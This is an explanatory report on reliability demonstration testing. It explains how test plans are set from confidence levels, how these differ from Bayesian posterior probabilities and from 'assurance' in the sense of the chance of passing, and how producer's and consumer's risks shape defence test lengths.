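# Assurance and Confidence in Reliability Demonstration Testing

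## Reliability tests and the two questions asked of them

A reliability demonstration test checks a product or system against a limit on how often it may fail. Engineers put the system through a planned number of uses, or run it for a planned number of hours, and count the failures. The system passes if the count does not exceed a maximum they set beforehand. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) lists the usual occasions for such a test: the development or launch of a new product, a change to an existing one, and an audit.

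People often confuse two probabilities attached to these tests. One measures how strongly a passed test supports the claim that the system fails rarely enough, and engineers usually express it as a confidence level. The other is the probability, estimated before the test, that the system will pass. Statisticians call this "assurance", a word that has several other meanings in the same literature.

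### The requirement and the test plan

Suppose a system is required to fail in fewer than 1 in 100 uses. Testers use it 299 times, and it passes only if it never fails. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100, which just misses the requirement, would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The testers choose 299 because it is the smallest number of uses that keeps this chance below 5%.

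Two numbers describe such a test: the number of trials, n, and the largest number of failures allowed for a pass, c. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) follows the usual convention in calling the pair (n, c) a test plan. The plan in the example is (299, 0). A plan of (473, 1) is about as likely to fail a system that just misses the requirement, but it allows one failure and requires 174 more trials.

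Plans that allow no failures are common because they need the fewest trials. Meeker, Hahn and Doganaksoy (2004) concentrate on these plans in *Planning Life Tests for Reliability Demonstration*. They also explain that, in general, a demonstration succeeds if the lower confidence bound on reliability, computed from the test results, reaches the target. They warn that it is still hard to demonstrate high reliability for a complicated system with a test of reasonable size and length.

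Engineers often state requirements in terms of reliability, the probability that the system works, instead of failure probability. A failure probability below 1 in 100 is a reliability above 99%. ASTM describes a shorthand in which "R99C90" means 99% reliability with 90% confidence. The example test would be R99C95.

### Counting failures in uses and in hours

Some products either work or fail when someone calls on them. A parachute is Wilson and Farrow's example. For these the test is a series of separate trials, and the standard model for the number of failures is the binomial distribution. If p is the true failure probability, the probability of exactly y failures in n trials is

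C(n, y) · pʸ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the n trials fail. With no failure allowed, the probability of passing is simply (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with p equal to exactly 1 in 100 would most likely fail two or three times in 299 uses. It would get through with no failure about 5% of the time.

The model assumes that the failure probability is the same in every trial and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the outcome of another. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Reliability testing* (2019) bases its procedures on both assumptions. It covers tests of many items as well as repeated tests of one item, so the 299 uses could be 299 parachutes dropped once each or one generator started 299 times. In either case the trials must resemble the conditions of actual use, since a buyer learns little about cold starts from 299 starts on warm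 afternoons.

For products that have to keep running, such as engines, tests count hours instead of trials. IEC's companion standard, also titled *Reliability testing*, covers products whose failure rate stays constant over time. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number of failures in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λT, and the probability of no failure is exp(−λT). Suppose the requirement is fewer than one failure per 100 hours. A system exactly at that limit would run for 300 hours without a failure about 5% of the time, so 300 hours of operation are almost equivalent to the 299 uses.

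A constant failure rate is a strong assumption because, as the US defence test-planning centre STAT COE (2013) points out, it excludes early failures from manufacturing defects, wear as the system ages, and any improvement during the test. Planners can relax it. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) use two Poisson models, one with a constant failure rate and one with a rate that can change over time as the developer updates the vehicles. They count disengagements as failures, meaning moments when the driver has to take back control from the car. Each of their plans sets the number of vehicles, the length of the test for each vehicle, and the maximum number of disengagements the fleet can have and still pass.

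### Prior and posterior distributions

Engineers don't know the true failure rate before a test, but they usually know something about it from design calculations, component tests and records of similar products. A prior distribution expresses this knowledge by spreading probability over the possible failure rates. A posterior distribution shows how those probabilities change after the test. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of each failure rate is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed result at that rate, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

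In a simplified case, an engineer believes that a new system is either very good, with one failure in 1,000 uses, or poor, with one failure in 50, and considers the two equally likely. The system passes a test if it completes 299 uses without a failure. A very good system would pass about 74% of the time, and a poor one about 0.24% of the time. If the system passes, the engineer should therefore raise the probability that it is very good from 50% to 99.7%.

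Practical priors cover a continuous range of failure rates. Wilson and Farrow give an example with emergency diesel generators for nuclear power plants. Their prior put the average probability that a generator works on demand at 97.5%. Adding the records of 63 generators at US plants raised the average to 99.0%. They then used this posterior as the prior for planning a new test.

### How much a pass proves, and how likely it is

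The buyer of a system and a regulator who must approve it both want to know how strongly a pass supports the claim about the failure rate. They have to rely on the system after the test, and their main worry is a system that passes even though its failure rate is too high.

Analysts can answer with either a confidence level or a posterior probability. The confidence level describes the test procedure and needs no prior. At 95% confidence, a system that only just misses the requirement passes the test at most 5% of the time. The posterior probability is the probability that the system tested meets the requirement, given a prior and the test result. The two numbers can differ greatly, and neither can be used in place of the other.

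The developer, or whoever else pays for the test, has to decide earlier. Before committing 299 systems or several months of operation, they want to know how likely the system is to pass. Wilson and Farrow assign this forecast to the producer, reasoning that the producer bears the risk of a failed test. If a good system fails by bad luck, its developer may have to do another round of design work and launch later.

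The engineer with the two-valued prior can answer both questions. If the system passes, the probability that it meets the requirement is 99.7%. But the probability that it will pass, averaged over the two possibilities, is only about 37%. This is low partly because there is an even chance that the system is poor, and partly because the plan is strict. Even the very good system, with a failure rate a tenth of the maximum allowed, would fail the test about one time in four.

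The confidence level does not reflect any of this. It would be 95% whatever the engineer believed about the system, even if the system had no hope of passing. In *Statistical Power Analysis in Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2022), Grundler, Dazer and Herzig make the same complaint about life testing, where planners commonly set the sample size from the confidence level alone. Such a plan controls the risk of wrongly accepting a product but does not estimate the chance that the test will succeed. They also assume that a requirement is unmet until a test provides evidence for it, so a failed test means only that the developer has not proved the claim, not that the claim is false.

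Sometimes one organisation has both concerns, as when a defence ministry pays for a test and also decides whether to accept the equipment. STAT COE therefore advises planners to consider the probability that a good enough system will pass, and suggests that this probability should usually be at least 80%.

### What "assurance" means

In this report, as in Wilson and Farrow's work, "assurance" means the probability that the test will end in success. It is the probability of passing averaged over the prior for the failure rate, as in the engineer's 37%. Wilson and Farrow took the idea from medical statistics, where Spiegelhalter and colleagues (1994) and O'Hagan and Stevens (2001) had proposed it as a way to choose the size of a clinical trial.

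Assurance is also called "expected power" or "average power" because it is statistical power, the probability that a study succeeds if the true effect has one particular value, averaged over a prior. Drug developers often call it the "probability of success", though they may count as success something more demanding than a statistically significant result. Grundler, Dazer and Herzig define "probability of test success" as the power of a reliability test at one assumed product lifetime. Because this power is not averaged over a range of lifetimes, it is a pass probability rather than assurance.

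Wilson and Farrow report that Meeker and Escobar introduced the term "reliability assurance test" in 2004 for a test in which earlier data count towards the result, so that fewer new trials are necessary. In the simplest case, a buyer who accepted 100 earlier failure-free uses of the same system at full value would need only 199 new ones to reach the 299. For Wilson and Farrow, a plan that uses old data only to choose the number of trials is still a demonstration test, and it becomes an assurance test if the old data also help to set the number of failures allowed.

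This usage is well established. *Bayesian Methods*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes assurance testing as a formal way to combine information from various sources and so reduce the testing needed to meet a requirement. Zheng and colleagues planned vehicle tests of this kind, using two years of California disengagement reports, mainly for Waymo's cars, to decide on further driving. In Hamada and colleagues' textbook chapter *Assurance Testing* (2008), the plan aims to guarantee that reliability meets a requirement at a desired level of confidence. "Assurance" in this tradition thus concerns what a pass proves, which is nearly the opposite of a forecast that the system will pass. A developer can still ask for the assurance, in Wilson and Farrow's sense, of a reliability assurance test.

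*Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) gives a third definition of assurance. The same test result can support a claim of high reliability with low confidence or of lower reliability with high confidence, and Joshi defines assurance as the point at which the two percentages are equal. After 299 uses without a failure, assurance is about 98.6%, meaning that one can claim a reliability of at least 98.6% with 98.6% confidence. When the developer will make only a few more units, reliability can take only certain values, and there may be no exact match. Joshi then takes the smaller of the two percentages at each possible reliability and uses the highest of these as the assurance. For example, three successful tests with five more units to come give a reliability of 75% with 78.4% confidence, so the assurance is 75%. This number summarises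 the result of a completed test and does not predict whether a test will be passed.

In systems and software engineering, assurance has a broader meaning and need not refer to a probability. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the field's current international vocabulary, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. This definition uses confidence to explain assurance, although test planners need to keep the two terms separate. An assurance case is the document that sets out those grounds. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a structured argument in which evidence supports detailed claims, which in turn support a general claim about the system, such as that it is secure or reliable.

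When the general claim is about safety, engineers call the document a safety case. The British nuclear industry was the first to formally introduce safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and developers have since used them for cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems. A passed demonstration test can serve as evidence in a safety case. The developer's earlier estimate of the chance of passing adds nothing to that evidence, though the developer may well have used it to decide whether to run the test.

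## What a confidence level says about the failure rate

To plan a test, engineers turn a requirement and a confidence level into a number of trials and a number of allowed failures. They start from a system that only just misses the requirement, because it is the unacceptable system most likely to pass. Any worse system would fail more often during the test.

### From the confidence level to the test plan

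Let p₀ be the limit that the requirement sets, here 1 failure in 100 uses, and let C be the confidence level. A plan (n, c) reaches that level if

P(at most c failures in n trials, when p = p₀) ≤ 1 − C

The left side is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 through c failures. For a given number of trials, Wilson and Farrow set c to the largest count that satisfies the condition.

If the plan allows no failures, the sum has a single term and the condition becomes (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

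n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p₀)

With p₀ = 0.01 and C = 0.95 the right side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials. For plans that allow one failure, ASTM simplifies the sum to

n(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

This has no neat solution for n, so planners try larger and larger values until the inequality holds. ASTM's guide lists the results for common cases. To show a failure probability below 1 in 100, a test needs this many trials:

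| Failures allowed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 | 388 | 473 | 662 |
| 2 | 531 | 628 | 838 |

With no failures allowed, raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of trials. Setting a stricter limit on the failure rate, p₀, increases the number much more. At 95% confidence, the test needs roughly 3/p₀ trials, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 failure-free trials. In one of ASTM's examples, 22 failure-free units demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence, or 95% reliability with only about 68% confidence.

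Because failures come in whole numbers, most plans are a little stricter than their stated confidence level. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% and can afford 400 trials. The plan cannot allow any failures, because if it allowed one, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 9% of the time. With no failures allowed, that system passes 1.8% of the time, so the test achieves about 98% confidence. No plan reaches 95% confidence with fewer than 299 trials.

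Wilson and Farrow mention that planners can replace the binomial distribution with a normal approximation. The approximation works badly when failures are this rare. In the example, planners using it would accept a system after 268 failure-free uses, but a system exactly at the limit would have a 6.8% chance of passing that test.

### The upper limit for the failure probability

Analysts can also report the highest failure probability compatible with the result at the chosen confidence level. If y failures occur in n trials, this upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of y or fewer failures is 1 − C. A system passes the test if the upper limit is no higher than p₀, so the limit and the pass mark come from the same calculation.

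If no failure occurs, the upper limit is

1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

After 299 failure-free uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.997% at 95% confidence, just inside the requirement. One failure in 299 uses would raise the limit to 1.58%, although the observed failure rate would be only 0.33%. When there are failures, software calculates the limit from the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. For y failures in n uses, the limit at confidence C is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters y + 1 and n − y has probability C. In an ASTM example with 3 failures among 250 units, the observed rate is 1.2% and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.1%.

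Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson limit, after Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). It is "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) contrasts it with methods that rely on a normal approximation. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) uses "exact" for the resulting guarantee that, at every sample size, the limits are right at least as often as the confidence level specifies.

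Exact 95% intervals can be right more than 95% of the time. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) warns that "exact" does not mean that the interval contains the true value exactly 95% of the time. For a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, the upper limit from 299 trials is never wrong, because the lowest limit such a test can produce is 0.997%, which is above the true rate of 0.1%. Some regulators insist on exact intervals because they guarantee at least the stated confidence level, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). That is sensible for a safety requirement, since a slightly optimistic approximation could let a bad system through.

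Software often reports a two-sided interval, which can mislead people who only care about the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is a one-sided 97.5% limit. After 299 failure-free uses that limit is 1.23%, which makes the system seem to have missed the requirement. The upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval is the right one to compare with a 95% requirement.

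### Limits for tests measured in hours

If failures occur at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution takes the place of the binomial. The upper limit for the rate is then the value at which the chance of r or fewer failures in T hours is 1 − C. A mathematical identity links sums of Poisson probabilities to the chi-squared distribution, another standard distribution in statistics software, and gives the limit directly:

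upper limit for λ = χ²(C; 2(r + 1)) / (2T)

Here χ²(C; k) is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls below with probability C. With no failures, the formula reduces to −ln(1 − C)/T, or about 3/T at 95% confidence.

The handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, that includes *How can Bayesian methodology be used for reliability evaluation?* gives the example of a system that runs for 800 hours and fails twice. The best estimate is one failure per 400 hours, but at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as one per 127 hours. With no failures, that limit would have been one per 267 hours. NIST also lists test lengths as multiples of the required average time between failures. To demonstrate an average of at least 100 hours between failures at 95% confidence, a test must run for 300 hours if no failures are allowed, 474 hours if one is allowed, and 630 hours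 if two are allowed.

The formula uses only the total running time, so testers can run many units for a short time. In a presentation on electronic parts, NASA (2023) considers 231 parts that each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, for a total of 231,000 hours. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about one per 77,000 hours. But no part has run for more than 1,000 hours, so the test could not reveal whether the parts start to wear out after, say, 5,000 hours.

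### What the 95% refers to

Clopper and Pearson described their limits as a prediction about an unknown proportion that would be correct in a specified percentage of cases "in repeated samples." NASA similarly explains that if someone repeated the same experiment many times and calculated a 90% interval the same way each time, the intervals would vary, but 90% of them would contain the fixed true failure rate. The percentage therefore describes how well the method performs over many uses.

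A confidence level does not give the probability that a particular system meets the requirement. *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2025) traces this to two meanings of "probability". In classical statistics, a probability is a long-run frequency. A system's failure probability is a fixed number, so the statement that it is below 1 in 100 is either true or false and has no probability between 0 and 1. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, so an engineer can be 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 100.

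A failure-free test is still a good reason to doubt that the failure probability is 1 in 100 or more, since a system that unreliable would rarely have passed. How much doubt is reasonable depends on what else is known about the system.

The confidence level belongs to the procedure, so it can change when testers depart from their plan. Suppose a team plans 299 uses with no failure allowed, sees one failure, and carries on to 473 uses without another. This result would pass under the (473, 1) plan, but the team would also have claimed success if the first 299 uses had been free of failures. With two ways to pass, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, so the team can claim only about 92% confidence. It could have claimed 95% if it had chosen the longer plan from the start.

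A 5% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which mistake it limits. The textbook passage *Reliability Demonstration* starts from the assumption that the system meets the requirement, and rejects the system only if the data show otherwise. With a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a system exactly at the limit, such a test would allow up to six failures in 299 uses. A system that failed twice as often as permitted would pass about 61% of the time. The usual demonstration test assumes that the system does not meet the requirement, and allows no failures in the same 299 uses. A buyer who sees "tested at the 5% level" in a report should check which assumption the testers made.

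### When most of the systems that pass are unacceptable

Suppose a buyer tests systems from many developers. Only 1% of the systems are good, failing once in 1,000 uses. The rest fail just over once in 100 uses, narrowly missing the requirement. To pass, a system must complete 299 uses without a failure.

Out of 10,000 systems, 100 meet the requirement, and about 74 of these pass. Slightly under 5% of the other 9,900 also pass, which is about 490 systems. The buyer then has about 564 systems that have passed at 95% confidence, and only 13% of them meet the requirement.

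The test worked as designed and rejected 95% of the unacceptable systems. The confidence level limits the share of unacceptable systems that pass, but the buyer needs to know the share of passing systems that are unacceptable. That share is 87% because so many of the systems tested were unacceptable.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds. A good system is about 15 times as likely to pass as one of the others, so a pass multiplies the odds that a system is good by about 15, from 1:99 to about 15:99. If 10% of the submitted systems were good, 62% of those that passed would be good, and if half were good, 94% would be. For the buyer to be 95% sure that a system that passed is good, about 56% of the submitted systems would have to be good.

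The result also depends on how bad the unacceptable systems are. If they failed once in 50 uses, very few of them would pass, and 76% of the systems that passed would be good, even though only 1% of those tested were good. A demonstration test is least informative when the systems cluster just outside the requirement. This could happen if developers improve a design until it seems barely good enough and then submit it.

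### The Bayesian statement with a uniform prior

For a single system there may be no record of similar ones to supply the prior. A common choice is then the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n trials without a failure, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Rescaling it so that the total is 1, and adding up the part below p₀, gives

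posterior probability of meeting the requirement = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

For 299 failure-free trials and a limit of 1 in 100, the posterior probability is 95.10%. The confidence calculation, 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ, gives 95.05%. The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra failure-free trial, so 298 real trials would be enough for a posterior probability of 95%.

The uniform prior, like the buyer's, gives the system only a 1% chance of meeting the requirement, since the range from 0 to 0.01 is 1% of the range from 0 to 1. A pass raises that chance to 95% under the uniform prior but only to 13% for the buyer, because the test rules out very unreliable systems much more easily than slightly unacceptable ones. The uniform prior implies a 90% chance that the system fails more than once in ten uses, and such a system has almost no chance of completing 299 uses. In the buyer's example, every unacceptable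 system is close to the limit and hard to detect.

*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011), a paper about loans on which borrowers rarely default, describes the uniform prior as the natural neutral choice for an unknown probability. That neutrality is doubtful for an engineered product. A uniform prior on a generator's failure probability implies an even chance that it fails on more than half of its starts, and few engineers would submit a generator for a test if they believed that.

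Another prior, the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 0, reproduces the exact upper limit without the extra trial, as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* explains. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 − p), so it gives more weight to high failure probabilities than the uniform prior does. The density rises so steeply near p = 1 that its integral is infinite, which means the prior is not a proper probability distribution. The posterior is still proper if the test includes at least one success. The paper on loan defaults calls this prior conservative. For tests measured in hours, a prior that is flat over all failure rates from zero upwards gives a posterior limit exactly equal to the chi-squared limit.

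Because of these matches, engineers often read a confidence level as a probability about the system and rarely notice a difference. This reading is correct only for someone who holds the matching prior, or one that leads to nearly the same posterior.

### When the two numbers differ

With few trials, even the uniform prior makes a visible difference. If the requirement is fewer than 1 failure in 10 uses and the system completes five uses without a failure, the confidence that it meets the requirement is 41%, while the posterior probability is 47%. The 95% upper limit for the failure probability is 45% without the prior and 39% with it. The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra trial without a failure, which changes the result much more when there are five real trials than when there are 299.

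Substantial prior knowledge can make the two numbers differ even in a large test. In the buyer's example they are 95% and 13%. Prior knowledge can also count in the system's favour. In an example from NIST, engineers' expectations for a new machine reduce the running time needed to confirm its failure rate from 2,140 hours to 1,756, with up to two failures allowed in both cases.

A change of plan also affects the confidence level and the posterior probability differently. The team that continued from 299 to 473 uses after a failure had to lower its confidence level, because the new procedure gave a bad system a second way to pass. The posterior probability depends only on the prior and the result, one failure in 473 uses, so with a uniform prior it is about 95% whatever the team had planned.

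Neither the confidence level nor the posterior probability measures how likely the system was to pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses is far more likely to pass than one that fails once in 100, but after a pass both have the same 95% confidence level and the same posterior probability under a uniform prior. Anyone who held that prior should have given the system only a 1 in 300 chance of passing, which is the average of (1 − p)²⁹⁹ over all failure probabilities p from 0 to 1.

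## The chance of passing when the true failure rate is assumed

A developer who wants to know the chance of passing a test can assume a true failure rate, work out the chance at that rate, and then do the same for other rates. The calculation needs no prior. For a plan (n, c) and a true failure probability p,

pass probability = Σ C(n, y) · pʸ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ, summed over y = 0, 1, …, c

At p = p₀, this is the sum engineers use to set the confidence level. In the test of 299 uses with no failures allowed, a system that fails once in 100 uses passes about 5% of the time. The chance is 22% for a system that fails once in 200 uses, 55% for one that fails once in 500, and 74% for one that fails once in 1,000.

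Engineers call a graph of the pass probability against the failure rate the operating characteristic curve. It starts at 100% for a system that never fails and falls towards zero as the failure rate rises. A perfect test would pass every system that meets the requirement and no others, so its curve would drop straight down at the limit. The curve for 299 uses falls much too early, so a system with half the permitted failure rate would fail this test 78% of the time.

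For tests measured in hours, Ellner and Mioduski (1992), in *Operating Characteristic Analysis for Reliability Growth Programs*, a US Army report, use the Poisson distribution. If the test lasts T hours and the system runs for M hours between failures on average,

pass probability = Σ exp(−T/M) · (T/M)ⁱ / i!, summed over i = 0, 1, …, c

Defence testers usually work with M, the mean time between failures, which is 1 divided by the failure rate. The chance of passing increases with M, so their curves rise from left to right. The formula contains T and M only as the ratio T/M. A system that averages 30 hours between failures therefore has the same chance of passing a 300-hour test as a system that averages 300 hours has of passing a 3,000-hour test, if both tests allow the same number of failures.

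### Producer's and consumer's risk

The classical consumer's risk is the probability that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit passes the test. Systems with higher failure rates are less likely to pass. For the test of 299 uses, the risk is just under 5%, which is 1 minus the confidence level that the test achieves.

The producer's risk is the chance that a good system fails the test, and calculating it requires assuming a true failure rate for that system. A rate exactly at the limit would be a poor choice, because the test is meant to reject such a system 95% of the time. If the assumed rate is the developer's target, the producer's risk is 26% for a target of one failure in 1,000 uses and 45% for one in 500.

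The plan therefore needs two failure rates, one for each risk. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, calls them the threshold (the least the buyer will accept) and the objective (what the buyer wants). An old US military handbook, quoted by the reliability engineer Schmieder (2012), calls the range between them a "zone of indifference", where a system is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The discrimination ratio is the objective time between failures divided by the threshold. A British defence manual from SARS, the Safety and Reliability Society, gives 1.5 to 3 as the practical range for this ratio and mentions 2 as a common choice.

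A smaller ratio requires a much longer test. With both risks at 20%, the test must last about 4 times the threshold time between failures for a ratio of 3, about 9 times for a ratio of 2, and about 21 times for a ratio of 1.5.

A pass mark that looks natural can have a large consumer's risk. In one of Schmieder's examples, a missile must work at least 80% of the time, and testers fire ten. They might pass it if no more than two fail, since the observed reliability is then at least 80%. But a missile that works only 70% of the time would pass this test about 38% of the time. (Schmieder's Poisson approximation gives 42%.) A missile that works exactly 80% of the time would fail the test about 32% of the time, so ten firings are too few to protect either the consumer or the producer.

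### Tests that allow no failures

If a test allows no failures, one short formula gives almost the whole curve. Suppose the true failure probability is r times the limit, so that p = rp₀. For small failure probabilities, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), and so

pass probability ≈ exp(−nrp₀) = [exp(−np₀)]ʳ ≈ (1 − C)ʳ

In a test that allows no failures, planners choose the number of trials, n, so that a system at the permitted failure rate passes with probability 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. A system whose true failure rate is a fraction r of the permitted rate therefore passes with probability of about (1 − C)^r. This formula is exact for tests measured in hours. At 95% confidence, a system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate passes such a test with probability 0.05^0.1, or 74%.

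Neither n nor p₀ appears in the result. A developer who has to show fewer than one failure in a million uses has the same chance of passing as one who has to show fewer than one in 100, if each system's true failure rate is below its limit by the same factor and each test is as long as its limit requires.

Solving for r gives the margin that a developer needs:

r = ln(pass probability) / ln(1 − C)

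For a 90% chance of passing at 95% confidence, r is 0.035, so the system must be about 28 times better than required. An 80% chance requires a system 13 times better, and a 50% chance requires one more than 4 times better. At 80% confidence, a system must be about 7 times better than required to have an 80% chance of passing.

In a zero-failure test, more trials lower the chance of passing, because each one is another opportunity to fail. Raising the confidence level to 99% lengthens the test from 299 trials to 459, and a system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate then passes only 63% of the time. The zero-failure test needs the fewest trials to reach a given confidence level, but it has a high risk of failing a good system.

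### Allowing failures in a longer test

A longer test can allow some failures and still reach the same confidence level. The three plans below all have a consumer's risk of about 5% at 1 failure in 100 uses, but they treat better systems very differently:

| True failure probability | 299 trials, no failures allowed | 473 trials, one allowed | 628 trials, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
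| 1 in 200 | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1 in 500 | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |

With 628 trials, a system that fails once in 500 uses will fail between one and two times on average, which the plan allows. The curve is steeper, so the test separates good systems from bad ones more sharply. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system now has to be 6 times better than required, instead of 28 times. If the plan allows ten failures, a factor of 2.4 is enough, but the test takes about 1,700 trials.

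Even so, the producer's risk can remain high in a long test. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* lists plans with a consumer's risk of 10%. The shortest lasts 7,780 miles, allows one failure and has a producer's risk of 58%. The longest lasts 18,550 miles, allows five failures and still has a producer's risk of 32%. These figures match a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures and a system that achieves 4,000, so a system twice as good as required would fail the longest test about one time in three.

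### Practice in US defence testing

US defence testers use operating characteristic curves to judge whether an operational test is long enough. In these tests, ordinary military users try a system under realistic conditions. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2016), training material from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of a radar that needs a 90% chance of running for 24 hours without a mission-ending failure. If the failure rate is constant, the radar must average at least 228 hours between failures. The planned test lasts 1,000 hours. At 80% confidence, the traditional level according to the course, the radar passes if it has no more than two failures. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to average about 650 hours between failures, nearly three times the requirement.

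The course warns against an older rule of thumb that a test should last three times the required time between failures. At 80% confidence such a test allows one failure, and a system twice as reliable as required would fail it about 45% of the time. The same system would fail only about one time in seven if the test were about ten times as long as the required time and allowed seven failures.

Avery and colleagues also use two standards to judge test lengths. Both set power at 80%, meaning that a system with the planned margin, assumed to make it 1.4 times as reliable as required, has an 80% chance of passing. The stricter standard sets confidence at 80% and needs a test about 30 times as long as the required time between failures. The weaker one lowers confidence to 50%, so a system that only just meets the requirement would pass about half the time, and the test is about 7 times the required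 time between failures.

In an assessment from 2013 and 2014, the course divides programmes' reliability measures into five groups by planned test length. The shortest tests were shorter than the required time between failures, and the longest met the stricter standard of 80% confidence and 80% power. Each group contained between 10% and 32% of the measures. At least two-thirds of the measures therefore had tests too short to meet that standard. At least a tenth had tests so short that even a run without failures would have given less than 63% confidence.

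According to the course, such gaps result from budgets, schedules and untestable requirements. It adds that a short test can still expose a system that falls far below its requirement, since such a system will fail many times during the test, but a short test is much worse at proving that a system is good enough.

The 80% levels are a convention. DOT&E set no default for either risk in its guidance and told programmes to justify their own choice. The Defense Department's manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) replaced the guidebook that contained this advice. It requires plans to describe the sample size and, "where appropriate", measures such as power and confidence, but prescribes no values for them. Roltsch reports that testers still often set both risks at about 20%.

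### A 20-hour requirement and a 33-hour goal

Schmieder uses the example of a hypothetical programme whose system must average at least 20 hours between failures. The operational test lasts 300 hours and is meant to demonstrate the requirement with 80% confidence. The developer aims for an average of 37 hours during development and expects it to fall by 10%, to about 33 hours, when ordinary users take over.

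A system that averages 20 hours between failures would fail 15 times in the test on average. For 80% confidence, the test can allow at most 11 failures, and this system would then pass about 18% of the time. If the test allowed 12, the system would pass 27% of the time, which is above the 20% limit. A system that averages 33 hours between failures would fail about nine times and pass about 79% of the time, close to the 80% that Schmieder gives.

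The same 33-hour system has a 98% chance of an observed average of at least 20 hours, which requires 15 failures or fewer. Its chance of passing is almost 20 percentage points lower, because demonstrating 20 hours with 80% confidence allows fewer failures. A developer could easily mistake the 98% for the chance of passing.

A later slide allows only nine failures in the same test because it uses the lower end of a two-sided 80% interval, which is a one-sided 90% limit. The 33-hour system then passes only 58% of the time, and the developer would have to reach about 41 hours to restore an 80% chance. Using a two-sided limit instead of a one-sided one thus doubles the producer's risk from 21% to 42%.

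Some real programmes had a much lower chance of passing. According to Schmieder, programmes have announced that they would demonstrate 80% confidence by completing a test with no more than a stated number of failures. One had a 25% chance of passing, given its design and test plan, and another had less than 5%. Schmieder attributes this to programmes choosing the consumer's risk and the test length separately and never checking the resulting producer's risk.

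DOT&E's *Reliability Growth*, a model plan for an example system called Dakota, includes this check. Dakota must average 17 hours between failures, and its operational test also lasts 300 hours. The plan states that if the true average is 26 hours, Dakota has a 73% chance of demonstrating the requirement with 80% confidence. The calculation allows up to 13 failures.

### Building for the test

In the 20-hour example, the developer has to build a 33-hour system to have a good chance of showing that it meets the 20-hour requirement. Schmieder objects that if users need only 20 hours, the extra reliability adds expense, time and weight only to pass one test. If they need 33 hours, the requirement should be 33 hours.

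Schmieder acknowledges that building to the test also has advantages. A system with a comfortable margin is likely to pass the first time, so it can reach users sooner and without repeated operational tests. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) likewise accepts that developers may build in more reliability than required, because this lets the buyer keep the consumer's risk low without making the system too likely to fail the test.

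Extra reliability may also pay for itself after the test. Avery and colleagues report that operation and support account for 60% to 68% of the total cost of ground combat vehicles, helicopters, surface ships and fighter aircraft. A system that fails less often needs fewer repairs, although these figures do not show how much a better design would save. Schmieder's objection is strongest for systems that have a short service life or perform worse with added weight.

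The conflict arises partly because the test is short. With a test of about 1,300 hours, a 25-hour system would have an 80% chance of demonstrating 20 hours at 80% confidence, so the developer would need a margin of only 25%. One programme in the course planned for a margin of this size. Its vehicle had to average 69 hours between failures, and the contract proposals included a development goal of 95 hours, which the planners expected to fall to 86 in operational use. At 86 hours, the vehicle would have an 84% chance of passing the planned test. But such a test takes thousands of hours, and the National Research Council notes that budgets often rule out tests long enough for a precise estimate.

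The buyer could instead accept more risk. If the 300-hour test required only 50% confidence, it could allow 14 failures. A system that averaged about 26 hours between failures would then have an 80% chance of passing. A 20-hour system would pass 47% of the time, and a 15-hour system, which clearly misses the requirement, would pass 10% of the time instead of 2%. Schmieder prefers sequential tests, which can stop early when the results are very good or very bad.

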